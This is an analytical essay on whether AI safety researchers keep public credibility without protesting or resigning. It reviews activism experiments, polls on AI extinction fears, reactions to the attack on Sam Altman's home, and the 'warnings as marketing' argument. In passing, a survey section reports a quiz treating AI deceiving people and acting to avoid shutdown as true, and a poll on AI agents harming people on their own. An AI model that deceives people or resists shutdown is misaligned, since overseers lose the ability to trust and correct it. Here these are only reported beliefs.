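The kind of policy a scientist recommends also affects credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation. AI researchers who want governments to slow development are asking for regulation, so they should not expect a similar gain.

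Advocacy can still make a scientist more credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the author told everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the second author more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But he also said he had removed all the tiles from his own garden, so readers may have been rewarding him for following his own advice, as participants in the earlier experiments rewarded the frugal climate researcher. Readers of the advocacy version were no more likely to feel called to action than readers of the neutral one.

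Scientists who reveal their party politics are seen as less credible. In *Politicized Scientists*, a University of Warwick working paper, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. Each scientist had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made them look strongly Republican, moderately Republican, neutral, moderately Democratic or strongly Democratic.

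| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |

Much of the penalty came from people in the opposing party. Democrats found the strong Republican 60% less credible than the neutral scientist, and Republicans found the strong Democrat 26% less credible. But Republicans found the moderate Republican slightly more credible than the neutral scientist. A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave similar results. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to guess the penalty, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment had found.

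This suggests that an AI researcher who protests will lose the most trust if listeners see the protest as a sign of party loyalty. Listeners currently have little reason to see it that way. In a September 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. If one party later made AI safety its own cause, a researcher could lose much more trust by marching.

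### Marching and getting arrested

Experiments on protest itself have had conflicting results. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In half the versions the protest was a legal march, and in the other half police arrested the protesters for civil disobedience. Some versions mentioned no scientist, while in others an environmental scientist either endorsed the protest or joined it.

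Fraser did not lose credibility by joining the protest. If anything, readers trusted him slightly more than when he only endorsed it, though the evidence for this was weak. There was much stronger evidence that his involvement did not affect trust in environmental scientists, as readers' answers were 38 times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. His involvement also did not change support for drilling, make readers like the activists more, or persuade them to give away more of a possible $100 prize.

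Many readers may have barely noticed Fraser. Only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest when they summarised the article. The experiment also compared him only with a scientist who endorsed the protest without joining it, so it cannot show how much readers would have trusted him if he had neither joined nor endorsed it.

Thürmer and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans read statements by two environmental scientists, one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media and one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians. In the second, 636 Americans read about one scientist who taught and organised lectures and another whom police had arrested for helping to block a railway.

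| Experiment | What the scientist did | Trust in the scientist | Trust in the field | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined a protest or only endorsed it | No clear difference | No difference | No difference in support for drilling or in donations |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first | Attended rallies or gave lectures | Competence 5.44 or 5.65 out of 7 | Not measured | No clear difference in agreement with the scientist |
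| Thürmer and colleagues, second | Blocked a railway or taught | Trust in findings 6.71 or 8.15 out of 10 | 5.13 or 5.52 out of 7 | Intention to act 6.31 or 6.99 out of 10 |

Attending rallies therefore did very little damage to the scientist's credibility. The gap in perceived competence was about 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary), which researchers usually consider tiny. Blocking the railway did much more damage. The gap in perceived expertise was 0.63 standard deviations, although the arrest had nothing to do with how much the scientist knew. Trust in the field fell too, but by less than half as much.

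These figures probably overstate how much protesting reduces a scientist's credibility. The scientist who taught also answered questions openly and gave "evidence-based information", so participants may have rated the teacher higher for being helpful as well as the activist lower for protesting. In the first experiment, the scientist who attended rallies said there was no strong divide between their research and their activism. That statement could make anyone suspect bias, and a scientist can protest without making it. Each participant also rated both scientists, which may have drawn attention to the contrast between them.

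The most important finding for the inaction objection is that getting arrested did not make the scientist seem more sincere, which it should have done if it works as a costly signal. Readers thought the scientist who blocked the railway cared slightly less about the environment than the one who taught, rating this concern at 5.96 out of 7 against 6.19. They also found the activist more hypocritical, at 2.49 against 1.75, though both scientists still came across as sincere. Perhaps people who disliked the blockade marked the activist down on everything.

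The loss was greatest among people who most needed persuading. Trust in the scientist's findings fell from 7.79 to 5.98 out of 10 among participants who did not consider themselves activists, and from 8.88 to 8.10 among those who did. Conservatives and people with little trust in science also reacted more strongly. A survey before and after the March for Science, a set of rallies in 2017, similarly found that liberals came to think better of scientists and conservatives came to think worse of them.

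A 2024 experiment by the psychologist Ronald Friedman is more encouraging for protesters. College students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist arrested at a protest than after reading about one who taught, and they found the arrested scientist no less credible. But the students were left-leaning and already supported environmental action, so they resemble an audience of AI safety researchers more than they resemble the general public.

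These experiments do not directly test the inaction objection, because participants never heard that the scientist who taught had refused to protest, or that a sincere person would have protested. A listener who hears "she says we may all die, but she won't even march" may trust her less than one who hears only that she teaches. However, the experiments suggest that marching would not simply restore the trust she had lost.

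### The activist's dilemma

In six experiments reported in *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people gave less support to movements that used extreme protest tactics. They define these as actions that people consider harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The result held for causes on both the left and the right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion.

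Participants considered the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less emotionally connected to the protesters and were less willing to identify with the movement. Their dislike of the tactics also reduced their support for the cause, largely regardless of their earlier views of it. This creates a dilemma, because extreme tactics also attract attention and put pressure on those in power, so a movement that avoids them may keep public sympathy but go unnoticed.

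James Ozden, who studies protest movements, objects in his critique *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments miss half of this trade-off because every participant had to read about a protest. In real life, many more people hear about an extreme protest than a polite one. As an invented example, suppose a march reaches one million people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches five million and wins over 1%. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000, even though the march persuades a larger share of its audience. But if the blockade instead puts off 1% of the people who hear about it, it loses the cause 50,000 supporters. Ozden's argument therefore works only if extreme protest still persuades more people than it repels.

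By this definition, Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's front door are extreme, while the marches between company offices probably are not. Hunger strikes do not clearly fit the definition, because a hunger striker makes a drastic sacrifice but harms nobody else and barely disrupts anything. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the public sees hunger strikers outside Anthropic.

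### Can radicals make moderates look reasonable?

An extreme group, which sociologists call a radical flank, might harm itself but help its moderate allies. If some people demand that a company stop all work on AI, a researcher who asks for independent safety tests may seem sensible by comparison, and officials may prefer to deal with the researcher.

Willer and Feinberg, who helped identify the activist's dilemma, concluded with Brent Simpson in 2022 that radical flanks can increase support for moderate factions. In 2024 Markus Ostarek, Ozden and others linked radical climate protests to greater public support for moderate organisations. These results are compatible with the activist's dilemma because radicals may lose supporters while moderates gain them.

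Real protests also seem to harm the cause less than the dilemma suggests. Dablander and colleagues cite German survey data in which concern about climate change rose after protests, with no significant difference between types of protest. In their own experiment, readers liked activists less when police arrested them than when they marched legally, but readers' support for oil drilling did not differ.

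The radical flank effect is a reason for AI safety researchers to let other people protest. Hunger strikers may make a researcher such as Evan Hubinger seem more moderate, but he would lose that advantage if he joined them. A researcher who stays at work while others blockade the building might therefore be more trusted and more useful. But no experiment has tested whether the effect applies to AI.

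The effect also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. People know the large environmental charities and can see that they differ from activists who block roads. Few people could explain how PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking at protests, differs from the similarly named Stop AI.

### How people have reacted to AI protests

No published poll appears to cover AI protests or hunger strikes. The closest is a survey in the 2025 paper *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which measured support for "public campaigns to slow down AI development". But the paper averages those answers with answers to two questions about government regulation, so someone who wants strict laws but dislikes demonstrations could still get a fairly high score.

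Some evidence comes from open letters, the mildest form of activism. A survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group associated with effective altruism, found that 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported the 2023 letters about AI risk, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). But many researchers who study present harms from AI, such as discrimination, were outraged, and Joanna Bryson, a prominent AI ethicist, called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference". Researchers who signed may therefore have lost more respect among their colleagues than among the public.

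Press coverage of hunger strikes has been partly sympathetic. In 2025 Dazed, a British culture magazine, interviewed the hunger strikers Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind and let them explain why they thought the situation was an emergency. The magazine mentioned that both men had a background in AI, which may have made their fears seem better informed. But credentials do not always help. According to Rationale, a 2026 study of protesting climate scientists found that a lab coat could win trust or provoke suspicion.

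### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

People had long told AI safety researchers that they would be violent if they believed their own warnings. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, some critics of the AI safety movement also said that the warnings caused violence. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes both charges. It asks how people who fear extinction can justify only writing and giving speeches, and it blames their ideas for the attack.

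The Dossier accepted that campaigners who condemned the attack seemed sincere, but others doubted even that. Dean Ball compared their condemnations to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice", according to The AI Daily Brief. The investor Marc Andreessen said that people who preach an apocalypse share moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. Despite his anger at the campaigners, Ball backed the July letter on pacing AI development three months later, supporting a milder version of what they wanted.

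The accused man, who is 20, had written about human extinction from AI. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of AI safety campaigners, told AFP that talk of extinction had radicalised him. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that the people who warned of extinction wanted violence.

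Peaceful groups had little control over how closely the public associated them with the man who attacked Sam Altman's home. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (2026), he had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. PauseAI said he had never been a formal member and that anyone could join its chat server. But The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) first described him as probably a PauseAI follower, and added the group's denial later. Stop AI also had to explain that co-founders who made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025 were no longer in the group.

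Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, feared that such attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. But the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. McAdam spoke within a week of the attack and relied on the history of other movements, so this was a prediction rather than a finding about AI.

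Some commentators put part of the blame on the AI companies. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and other chief executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human existence. Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint and added that fear is effective marketing. In July, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) quoted experts who said that people can also become desperate when they hear that disruptive AI is inevitable. If so, AI enthusiasts may also have contributed to the anger.

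The attack may have made it harder for employees to criticise their companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected in a public post to lumping all critics together as doomers. He later said that Lehane's full remarks had given him a better impression. Wolfe was able to disagree openly, but a more cautious colleague might have kept quiet after reading Lehane's words.

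In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was monitoring its opponents. A company has good reason to watch for threats after an attack on a rival's chief executive. But researchers who hope to work at Anthropic may be more reluctant to join a lawful march if they think the company might notice.

The attack does not seem to have made the public dismiss the danger. At the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition to local data centres also rose 12 percentage points after early spring, to 61%, even though someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers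 Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* also reports that Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable.

These polls cannot isolate the effect of the violence. Coxon's thread and several accidents with AI agents came between the attack and the Quinnipiac poll, and people oppose data centres for reasons such as electricity prices. The polls also measured attitudes to AI rather than to the people who warn about it, and somebody could come to fear AI more while trusting PauseAI less.

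### Resigning instead of marching

None of these experiments includes a scientist who resigns. This gap is important because resigning is a sacrifice that disrupts little outside the workplace, whereas a scientist who blocks a railway and goes to jail also disrupts other people's lives. Participants in Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment may have objected to the blockade and given the scientist some credit for risking arrest, but the results show only the combined effect.

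The comparison between marches and arrests in Dablander and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. Readers trusted Fraser about equally whether he marched legally or took part in a protest that led to arrests. Perhaps neither the sacrifice nor the disruption affected their trust, or perhaps the two effects cancelled out. To find out, researchers could compare trust in scientists who only give a warning with trust in those who resign and in those who cause disruption without sacrificing anything.

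Resigning may be better for a researcher's credibility than disruptive protest. Feinberg and colleagues found that people turn against a movement when they consider its tactics immoral, and few would consider it immoral to leave a job. Resigning also removes the suspicion that a researcher is protecting a salary, whereas an employee who protests still has one to protect. But a former employee may seem to bear a grudge, and some will suspect that the resignation is an advertisement for the next job, as Landymore did after Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic.

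Resigning can also draw attention without the disruption that makes people less sympathetic to protesters. Coxon's thread reached a very large audience, and people with inside knowledge of the companies supported him. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right and that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. But Sharma's resignation reached far fewer people, and many others have left AI companies without the public noticing.

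## Does the public trust AI researchers and believe their warnings?

None of the scientists in the protest experiments worked on AI, and the public may already see AI researchers differently from other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general.

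### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Walter and colleagues surveyed 1,716 adults about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025, and 1,538 about climate scientists in November 2023. Respondents rated 13 statements about each group from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, readiness to correct mistakes, and benefit to other people. A higher score is more favourable in every row of the table except the last.

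| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all 13 statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

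Walter and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored lowest. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by about as much on trustworthiness (0.59 points) as on unintended consequences (0.52 points).

AI scientists trailed by only 0.26 on competence, so people who distrust them mostly seem to think that they know their subject but may be biased or have the wrong values. Researchers who warn of extinction could have trouble convincing these people, who will look for a motive even if they don't question the researchers' expertise.

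Opinions of AI scientists depended much less on politics than opinions of other scientists. Respondents' ideology and choice of news media together explained about 7% of the variation in their ratings of AI scientists, compared with 38% for scientists in general and 49% for climate scientists. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter said that AI had not become a partisan issue in the United States, "at least not yet". That may be changing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats, but only about half of Republicans, said that AI was developing too fast.

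"AI scientists" are a broader group than AI safety researchers, and most of them have never warned the public about extinction. Respondents may picture an engineer at OpenAI, or even Sam Altman. Some may also give AI scientists a low score for prudence because they believe the safety researchers, since anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to say that AI science has unintended consequences. The survey therefore shows that people trust AI researchers as a group less than climate researchers, but not that they reject the safety researchers' warnings.

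### Researchers and executives

Americans trust researchers outside AI companies much more than they trust the companies' leaders. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Asked whose guidance on AI safety they would trust most, 69% chose AI researchers at universities or nonprofits, or international bodies, and far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but the descriptions of advanced AI that respondents read gave arguments from both sides.

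The full poll results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) put company executives and engineers in a single category, so a respondent who distrusted Altman could not rate a safety researcher on his staff separately. The categories also suggest that an employee might gain trust by changing jobs. Joe Benton and Josh Engels, for example, left one of the less trusted groups for one of the more trusted when they moved from a frontier company to the nonprofit METR. Nobody knows whether people who remembered their old jobs would trust them more after the move.

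One in five respondents trusted nobody on AI safety, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. The worried people who trust nobody may have become worried without listening to researchers, or they may have concluded that everyone who understands AI has an interest in building it.

Trust in company leaders is very low. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not much, and 45% had none at all.

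Warning people about AI does not seem to protect an executive from this distrust. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* covers an August 2026 survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, who has talked about the dangers of AI for years, and about 70% distrusted Altman. Respondents may dislike both men for being rich or for threatening their jobs, so the survey is weak evidence of how they judged the warnings.

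### How many people think AI could destroy humanity?

Five American polls came out in the month after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes Politico's poll, which had the most direct question about the end of humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* cover polls about harm more generally.

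| Pollster and date (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov for CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Ipsos for Reuters, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |
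| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, published in October | Adults nationwide | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans called the risk of AI destroying humanity moderate, significant or almost certain, which headlines reported as 63% thinking AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and someone who puts the chance at 5% might reasonably choose it. Excluding the "moderate" answers lowers the total to 37%. Landymore (2026) also reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

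In a Public First poll, one American in six said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. That is much more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", although his covers only the next ten years and the poll set no deadline. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, according to a Ukrainian report on the poll.

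Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned, which is easier to agree with than a claim that extinction is likely. The 73% who expressed concern may be like a parent who is very concerned about a disease that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her child. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which bothered them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing it on their own.

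The 2025 survey gives some evidence that belief in the danger does not come from ignorance, but its measure of knowledge was skewed. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so respondents inclined to believe alarming things about AI would have scored better whether or not they knew much about it.

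### Did Coxon's thread change people's minds?

The best way to find out would be to compare answers to the same question before and after 8 September, but none of the polls in the table allows this for extinction. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned AI could end the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute. The 73% that Quinnipiac found 18 months later does not show that fear doubled, because Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a much weaker idea than AI that ends the human race, and the two pollsters use different methods.

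Pollsters did repeat some broader questions. Quinnipiac found in April 2025 that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and in September 2026 that 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The second figure had hardly changed since March 2026, so most of the increase came at least five months before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views worsened most.

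The share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, chance could produce a difference of up to about four points, so these polls are little evidence that Coxon's thread changed Americans' general opinion of AI. The thread may still have persuaded people that extinction was possible without making them gloomier about AI at work or at school.

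*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

The title is unfair to those voters, since a person can care about an issue without ranking it among their top two concerns. But their answers resemble the behaviour that critics find suspicious in researchers, because about nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely did not rank it that high. Some may have thought that no politician would do anything about it, and others may have given an answer they did not really believe. Critics who expect sincere researchers to drop everything and protest should at least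 notice that ordinary people who say the same things don't do so either.

### Sharing the fear without trusting the speaker

In Quinnipiac's September poll of Americans, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore belong to both groups (73 + 74 − 100), which means they distrust AI company leaders but share a fear with two of them, Altman and Amodei.

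People can believe AI developers' warnings and still blame them for creating the danger. Distrust can also make the danger seem worse, since a powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of people who might cut corners. Or the fear may have come first and turned people against the companies. The accidents with AI agents in the summer could also have caused both. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

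The polls also don't show where people got the idea that AI might kill them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity. He was more worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. Someone who fears AI because of a film or a news story about hacking may not have heard of Hubinger, so high levels of fear are weak evidence that people find researchers credible.

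### What one audience did after hearing a researcher

A survey at a Harvard book event comes closer to measuring the effect of a particular speaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members answered the same survey questions by phone before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

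They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer after the event, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
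|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The experts' small decline comes from only two people. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

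The listeners were unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half already thought catastrophe about as likely as not. They may have felt obliged to agree with a guest who had just spoken, and nobody asked them again a month later. No comparison group heard a different speaker or read the same arguments on paper. Soares was also one of the two researchers who reported the results.

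About 180 people came, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not complete the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the share who moved upwards falls from 33% to 22%. It would be more worrying if some of them left early because they found Soares unconvincing.

The questions were about AI, not Soares, so the answers don't measure whether people trusted him. He works for a nonprofit and wants companies to stop building superintelligence, so his job fits his warning better than an Anthropic employee's does. The audience might have reacted differently to someone from Anthropic making the same case, but testing this would require a second event with a different speaker.

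### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

People who doubt a researcher's sincerity usually suspect a financial motive for the warning. Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, makes a careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI and may never earn them back. In his view, they will get their money back only if people let AI into most of their working and private lives, and people will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. Serazio writes that a machine that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf", and he concludes that warnings of extinction help to sell AI.

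The timing helps his case. Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was considering a sale of its own. A warning could be profitable even if it impressed investors only slightly. At a valuation of $2 trillion, an increase of half of one percent would be worth $10 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, who include many of its staff.

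Warnings may also help the leading AI companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that if AI is dangerous, it seems to follow that only a few companies can build it safely. Investors would want to own a share of those companies, and regulators might make it harder for others to join them.

Serazio thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and he does not accuse anyone of lying. This makes his argument harder to refute than the claim that the warnings are a hoax, but much less useful to critics who doubt researchers' sincerity. If a sincere warning helps to sell the product as well as a cynical one does, its effect on sales cannot show whether it was sincere.

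Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that the warnings are older than the companies. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they say they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI would be foolish, and that before Amodei joined the company, they advised him against making AI systems ever larger. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had a product to sell. This is a good defense of the people who first raised the alarm, but it does not clear an executive who took up the warning later, when it might have been profitable.

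They also point out that executives often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, he would have had good reason to repeat the warning there. A cynic could answer that he tailored his message to his audience, because powerful technology attracts investors but prompts legislators to regulate. But then he left extinction out of his testimony for commercial reasons, and the 2015 warning may have been what he believed.

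Fear also seems unlikely to attract ordinary customers. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters saw AI positively, and says that a message that works for raising money scares consumers. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* calls it odd that founders who volunteered to compare their product with pandemics and nuclear war are now baffled by the public's hostility. That hostility could be expensive for AI companies, since 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll wanted them to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

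Serazio's own research offers some evidence against his theory. He has studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI, and the ones he describes promote it for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. He also found themes of efficiency and help for people starting businesses. Companies evidently prefer to make AI look friendly when they advertise to consumers. The marketing explanation is more plausible for investors, who may not mind a frightening product if they expect it to dominate the economy.

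AI companies have not always acted as if they were using fear to raise the price of their shares. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to a report on the Politico poll in Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. A company using fear in this way would have done better to sell its shares while the fear was fresh. However, Altman may have had other reasons for waiting, and a company that does not list its shares still needs private investors.

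How far a listener should discount a warning depends on who gives it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks any given speaker is as likely to be sincere as not. If 60% of sincere executives warn of extinction, and 40% of insincere ones do too because they expect to profit from it, an executive who gives the warning has a 60% chance of being sincere, up only slightly from 50%. If sincere academics warn at the same rate as sincere executives, but only 5% of insincere academics do, since they have nothing to gain, an academic who gives the warning has about a 92% chance of being sincere. A profit motive makes an executive's warning less informative, but it is no reason to think the danger is smaller than it seemed before the executive spoke.

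Safety researchers at the companies fall between these cases. Many of them own shares, as executives do. But Hubinger said publicly that his company has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which employees trying to promote their company would not usually say.

### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

In Politico's September poll, about half of the respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26%, whom Landymore calls "a loud minority", said the leaders meant such statements as marketing, to make their products look more powerful or important. Roughly two in three of those who took a side thought the warnings were sincere.

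This result seems to count against the inaction objection, because the question was about the leaders of AI companies, whose conduct fits the warning worse than anyone else's. They not only fail to protest but also compete to build the technology they call dangerous, yet only about a quarter of Americans concluded that they did not mean their warnings. Many respondents must have reconciled the warnings with the work or seen no conflict between them.

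But respondents may have been less cynical than they would have been a month earlier, when there was less talk of slowing down. On 12 September, the day before polling began, the press reported that Amodei had published an essay calling on American companies to slow down together. Altman and Musk endorsed it. Some respondents may have thought that the leaders were finally acting on their fears.

The two answers also left out much of what a doubter might think. Someone who suspects that AI leaders have talked themselves into a fashionable fear, or that they value the belief without really holding it, would call their warnings neither sincere nor marketing. Such people may be among the roughly one in four who chose neither answer.

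People who think AI leaders are sincere do not necessarily trust them. If about half of Americans in mid-September thought AI leaders meant their warnings about extinction, and 74% at the end of the month had little or no trust in such leaders, then at least 24% held both opinions, provided that few people changed their minds in between. These people may doubt the leaders' judgement or think them willing to risk other people's lives. A researcher who proved that he was sincere could still fail to gain their trust.

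### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies what an AI researcher does and measures whether people believe the researcher's warning. It also appears that nobody has tested whether the same warning is more convincing from a safety researcher than from an executive. The surveys compare researchers and executives only as categories, and the Politico question did not mention researchers. Claims that AI researchers lose or keep their credibility by staying in their jobs are therefore based on studies of other scientists or on guesswork.

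The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Every participant could read that a named researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%. Some would learn nothing else about her. Others would each read one more fact: that she works on making an AI company's models more powerful, does safety research at that company, has resigned from it, has signed a letter calling for a slowdown, or declined an invitation to a protest. Participants would then rate her competence, sincerity and bias separately, and give their own estimate of the risk.

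The version with no information about her conduct matters most, because the climate experiments could not separate a penalty for bad conduct from a reward for good conduct. If participants trusted the researcher who declined to protest as much as the one whose conduct they knew nothing about, her inaction would not have reduced their trust. If they trusted her less only when somebody added that a sincere person would have protested, the critics' argument would have reduced their trust more than her inaction did.

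Such a study would need to be fairly large, because some of the differences are probably small. Researchers would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, or about 2,400 people for all six. That is slightly more than the American sample in Politico's poll.

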